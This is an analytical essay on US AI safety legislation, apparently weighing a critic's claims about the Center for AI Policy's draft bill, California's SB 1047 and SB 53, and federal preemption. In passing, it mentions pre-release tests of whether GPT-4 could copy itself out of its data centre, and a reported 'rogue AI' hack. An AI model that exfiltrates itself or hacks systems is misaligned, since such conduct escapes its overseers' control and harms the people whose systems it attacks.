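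The bill would have been hardest on open-weight models. It told regulators to weigh the benefits of these models fairly, which Green-Lowe (2024) cited in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* as protection for open-source developers. Mowshowitz thought this promise was nearly meaningless. The bill's criteria for deployment included the developer's ability to monitor a model, shut it down and stop people from training away its safeguards, and a developer can do none of these once anyone can download the model. He concluded that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal, and he approved of that. Those who share the Alliance's support for open-weight models have good reason to accept his reading of the bill.

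The bill also imposed strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Mowshowitz supported the principle but thought this version probably went too far. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit could bring 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without applying for one was only a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz noticed that this gave reckless developers a reason not to apply.

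The worst provision Mowshowitz found concerned rules that Congress had struck down. Under existing law, an agency can't reissue substantially the same rule after Congress rejects it. Under the bill, a rule would no longer count as the same if one important threshold or consequence differed by 20%. If Congress rejected a rule with a $100,000 fine, for example, the agency might bring it back with a $120,000 fine. He called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

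### Who could declare an emergency

The Federalist article says the new agency would have "the unitary ability" to declare a state of emergency. It quotes powers to seize model weights, bar named people from AI systems and hardware, and order a general moratorium on frontier AI. Mowshowitz lists much the same powers, so Chau did not invent or exaggerate them. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the president, not the agency, would declare the emergency. It could last up to a year, and anything longer would need Congress's approval.

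There was apparently a second way to start an emergency. Neil Chilson wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the agency's administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval, which implies that the administrator could act first and seek approval later. Chau was therefore right that one official could start an emergency alone, but he left out the main checks on that official, which were the time limit and the need for the president's approval.

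Mowshowitz defends the emergency powers by asking critics whether a president who believes an AI system poses an imminent threat to national security should wait for Congress to pass a law. It is a good question, and Chau's article doesn't address it. But it is a stronger argument for a power to stop a dangerous system than for a power to halt the entire industry.

### The Center's second bill and its closure

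In April 2025 the Center published a narrower draft, which it said would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, rely on private auditors to check the largest systems, and compensate innocent parties after an emergency intervention (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Green-Lowe described it as more "Republican-friendly", with less bureaucracy.

By then the Center was nearly out of money. In an appeal the following month, Green-Lowe said it had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month, and that its usual donors had refused to give anything in 2025. He named Open Philanthropy among the funders he had approached without success. The Center closed later that year after more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. The former staff member blamed hasty hiring and internal disagreement as well as funders' caution about advocacy.

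No public record shows that Open Philanthropy funded the Center. The former staff member could find only one Open Philanthropy grant to an advocacy group of this kind, and it went to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Open Philanthropy may have given the Center an unpublished grant, but Chau's phrase "Open Philanthropy-linked" is not evidence of one. Most readers would take the phrase to mean that Moskovitz paid for the bill.

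The Center did depend on donors who feared human extinction from AI. Its backers included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Green-Lowe had been an effective altruist for 15 years, and he wrote that in 2024 several donors had sent six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Chau was right about the kind of donor behind the bill but apparently wrong to trace the money to Moskovitz. That error weakens his article's account of Moskovitz's fortune as the common source of the bill and the appointments, since the largest funder in the field turned down the group that wrote the bill.

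Criticism like Chau's may have contributed to the Center's closure. A government relations professional who replied to Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that press coverage tying AI safety groups to their funders had made high-profile donors wary of federal policy work, but didn't know whether it had affected the Center's donors.

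## SB 1047 and the fight over state AI laws

The Center for AI Policy's draft never became law, but a safety bill in California lacked only the governor's signature. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, was one of its sponsors, the California term for outside groups that help write and promote a bill. Chau called the nonprofit "an extremist organization" and said it thinks AI research is likely to cause human extinction. In its best-known statement, from 2023, the Center for AI Safety called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, which people can sign even if they think extinction is unlikely.

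Chau attributed the bill to rich donors. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which published the supporters' account after the bill failed, traces part of the bill's origin to a woman who explained AI risk to a state senator. She had worked out her pitch on the car ride to his office.

### What the bill required

The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed applied to "covered models". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), these were models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, or altered with more than $10 million of further training. The bill required their developers to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and take reasonable care in following it. The protocol had to cover testing, protection against theft and safeguards against dangerous abilities, but developers chose the details. They also had to be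 able to shut down every copy they controlled.

The harms in question included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains, and companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify their customers. Under a late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, employees could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general without retaliation.

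Supporters thought this was a modest burden. In May 2024, Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* argued that compliance would cost little compared with training, and that leading companies already did much of the work. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had tested whether it could help build weapons or copy itself out of its data centre. Brookings added that developers already owed the public reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mainly spelled out what that meant. If both points are right, the bill would have changed little at the most careful companies, and its value would have been in holding less careful ones to the same practices and stopping any company from quietly dropping them.

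### Prison, malware and the Frontier Model Division

Chau made his case in *Block SB 1047*, a From the New World post that came out soon after the state senate passed the bill on 21 May. The bill's 16 May text is therefore the fair one to judge his argument against. The next version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dated 5 June, shows both the old wording and the new.

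Chau wrote that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used", and quoted a senate committee's estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on extra incarceration. The bill did carry a criminal penalty, because developers had to certify, under penalty of perjury, either that they met its requirements or that their model was safe enough for a "limited duty exemption" from most of them. But perjury in California means stating something you know to be false, so a wrong prediction would not be perjury. A developer who made an honest mistake about an exemption could stay within the law by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until it met the other requirements. A mistake discovered later might bring a civil suit, but not prison unless the developer had lied.

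His main example concerned derivative models, which the bill defined to include any copy or modification of a model and any combination of it with other software. Chau argued that if a model wrote a simple introductory email and a criminal sent it with a link to malware, the developer could be liable because the criminal had combined the model with malicious software. The definition was indeed broad, but his example does not account for the rest of the bill, which covered only catastrophic harm that would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model, and anyone can write an introductory email. Adding a link to a model's text also probably does not combine the model itself with anything.

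Further training was a more serious problem. Under the May text, if someone downloaded a model and trained it until it was far more dangerous, the original developer would still be responsible for having taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's worst flaw and suggested shifting responsibility once the new training used 25% of the original computing power, a figure the June amendments adopted. But 25% of a very large training run costs tens of millions of dollars, while Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for almost every such change.

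Chau was therefore right that the bill would have burdened open-weight models most. It placed no duties on startups that merely built on other companies' models, but, as he warned, they might have had fewer models to build on if developers had responded by keeping their best ones closed.

He was less accurate about the Frontier Model Division, a proposed office in the state's Department of Technology. He wrote that its officials would have "broad powers to direct criminal liability and change regulatory standards at will". The Division could charge fees to cover its costs, review certifications, issue guidance and advise the attorney general, but only the attorney general could sue. It also could not approve or block a release, so developers would not have faced the "months to years of compliance applications" that Chau predicted. His claim about standards was stronger, because developers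 had to implement the Division's guidance and their protocols had to meet any further criteria it set, which made the guidance much like regulation.

In his May article, Mowshowitz answers Chau by name on this subject, though he is responding to Chau's earlier impact analysis, not to *Block SB 1047*. In that analysis, Chau wrote that the bill concentrated power, "even military power", in the Division. An Alliance call to action also warned of "police powers" and of jail for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Mowshowitz called these claims false, and the bill's text supports him. But his summary of the Division's role, which ends with "That's all", plays down the duty to follow its guidance.

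### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Chau's claim about startups depended on the bill's computing threshold. The May text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with enough computing power to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

If one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million. At $1 an hour, it would cost about $69 million. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cites similar rough estimates from the time by Anthropic's Jack Clark of $70 million and $110 million, depending on the chips.

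A fixed FLOP threshold thus reaches cheaper projects as prices fall, as Chau wrote. The "similar performance" clause would have sped this up, because training methods improve too. If better methods halved the computing needed, a developer paying $1 an hour could match the 2024 standard for about $35 million. Dean Ball had raised the same problem in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional when the bill first came out. Mowshowitz replied to such critics that the clause was meant to catch dangerous abilities, for which FLOP was only a proxy. He added that developers of models no more capable than existing safe ones could claim an exemption. The exemption would have spared them most of the work, but they would have had to certify it under penalty of perjury.

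The June amendments removed the performance clause and added a floor. A model now had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and also cost more than $100 million to train at market prices, a figure that would rise with inflation. On the same assumptions about chips, and ignoring inflation, the change works like this:

| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Training needed for coverage after June |
|---|---|---|
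| $2.00 | $139 million | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | More than 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | More than 2.88 × 10^26 FLOP |

Once the price of renting a chip falls below about $1.44 an hour, the bill's dollar threshold determines which models it covers, and models drop out of coverage as chips get cheaper. Mowshowitz complained that the law would now weaken over time instead of getting stronger.

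This answered most of Chau's objection about startups. A state agency could have adjusted the FLOP figure from 2027, according to Inside Global Tech, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Chau still wrote in a summer update for From the New World that the latest amendments "make the bill worse", without naming the change he meant. The final bill did make his objection slightly more relevant again, because a well-funded startup might spend $10 million altering someone else's covered model.

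### The August amendments and "The Endgame"

Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Lying in a safety document would now bring civil liability instead of a perjury charge. Developers would have to take reasonable care, a standard courts have applied for centuries, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for that last change, and Brookings thought it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. The change also brought the bill closer to Chau's principle of punishing harm rather than regulating the tool, although the defendant would still be the developer.

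In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved" on criminal liability, but wrote that it would still fine researchers who published open models "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". The June text had capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, so a developer that had spent $100 million on computing power would have faced a fine of at most $10 million. Hardly any individual or small company could have trained a model covered by the bill.

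His argument was stronger when he quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She objected that liability for downstream use would harm open-source development and that catastrophic risks were a federal matter. The August changes did not resolve either objection.

Chau also accused Wiener of holding the changes back until August for publicity. But Wiener had amended the bill six times by 5 June, and the sixth round addressed some of Chau's complaints. Wiener told KQED that he made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom during a budget deficit.

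They also disagreed about what had happened to the Frontier Model Division. The Center for AI Safety announced its "elimination", while Chau said Wiener had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly committee's analysis, written before the August amendments, already discusses the Board, so this was not simply a change of name. But Brookings describes the Board as replacing the "previously broader" Division, with the job of updating the thresholds and issuing technical guidance. The Division was gone, but some of the influence over standards that Chau disliked had passed to the Board.

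### The veto

The state senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly approved an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the senate accepted the changes 30–9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill sorted models by size and cost instead of risk. In his veto message, he wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". Chau objected for nearly the opposite reason, that the bill would cover too many models. Newsom also wanted the law to consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, which partly matched Chau's preference for rules about use. But Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California should not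 wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Chau's effect on the outcome is hard to detect. He was signatory number 102 on an *Open Letter* asking for the veto. Much larger organizations had also come out against the bill by then. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, had organized a letter from more than 140 of them, and Andreessen Horowitz ran its own campaign. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged a veto and that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed the bill too. A Democratic governor had more reason to listen to these opponents than to Chau's small group in Washington.

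The amendments don't show much influence from Chau either. The 25% rule matched a supporter's suggestion, and the limit on lawsuits came from Anthropic. Chau may have had more effect through his slogans. Brookings argues that false claims about the bill, including those about perjury, helped produce the amendments, and it quotes the "thoughtcrime" line without naming the Alliance. It also criticizes Y Combinator for promoting the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Chau wrote something very similar in *Block SB 1047*, but other critics were making the same claim, so Y Combinator may not have taken it from him.

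### SB 53 and what followed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. In July, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rewritten it around recommendations from experts Newsom had convened. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI and business groups opposed it and asked for a national policy instead. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that Newsom signed it in September, after industry lobbying had weakened it.

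SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require them to hire auditors or maintain a way to shut their models down. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

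Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory outside verification and kill switches, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). He had vetoed SB 1047, which contained versions of both.

### Preemption

In *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article for Reason, Chau warned that SB 1047 could have unintended consequences for the whole country. The bill's reach was national. Wiener himself said it would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based.

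Chau wanted Congress to preempt this kind of state law, meaning that federal law would override it. With Dean Ball and the lawyer Van Lindberg, he published a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from restricting AI research and the publication of models. It included a "rebuttable presumption" that someone who misuses a model is responsible for the harm. The user could rebut this by showing that the model had failed, in which case the developer might share the responsibility or bear all of it. Chau acknowledged in his From the New World post on the draft that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, would raise different questions of liability. Those questions have become far more important as companies have put agents to work.

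Chau's draft left states free to regulate misuse and the use of AI in particular industries, so it would apparently have allowed many of the rules he himself attacked in an article for UnHerd (2025) that January. The article criticized a Texas bill and more than ten similar ones in other states. Those bills would have made organizations that use AI in fields such as hiring, lending and health care responsible for avoiding "disparate impact", where a seemingly neutral rule affects one protected group worse than another. If a hiring model rejected women more often than men, the employer might be held responsible even if nobody intended to discriminate. Chau feared that such laws would push companies towards censorship and racial balancing.

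He also linked the bills to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that had received federal grants under Biden, and noted that its chief executive denied drafting or supporting them. Texas enacted a much narrower law that June, under which disparate impact alone does not prove an intent to discriminate.

Chau may have left Alliance for the Future by this period, so its statements may not be his. In March 2025 the Alliance asked the Trump administration to consider stopping states from creating their own liability or licensing rules for AI. Two months later a House committee approved a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. The Alliance's *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI* strongly supported the moratorium. The House text would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, including laws already on the books, though the Alliance described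 it as a temporary pause on "new state-level laws". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

Opponents of preemption argue that if Congress blocks state AI rules without passing its own, the country will have no rules made specifically for AI. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* answered that states could still have enforced general laws on safety, privacy and child protection. But those laws don't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The Alliance also argued that nobody would expect each state to set its own standards for aviation safety or nuclear research. This comparison weakens the Alliance's case, because federal agencies license pilots, aircraft and reactors, and the Alliance opposes licensing AI.

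Many supporters of SB 1047 also preferred a federal law. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* said that everyone agreed on this, but that Congress had "essentially no chance" of passing one soon. In October comments to the White House, Alliance for the Future (2025) called the lack of a national framework the greatest barrier to AI development and again asked for preemption. It wanted "innovation-friendly guardrails" but proposed no specific duty for developers of the most powerful models.

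Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that the White House had meanwhile come to see SB 53 as another reason for a federal block on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states with the loss of broadband money and asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

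SB 53 was still in force in mid-November 2026, when Moses described that task force as the source of the federal threat to California's laws and mentioned no act of Congress that had overridden them. Wiener won the election to succeed Pelosi in the House that month, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. He will therefore have a vote on any future preemption bill that reaches the House.
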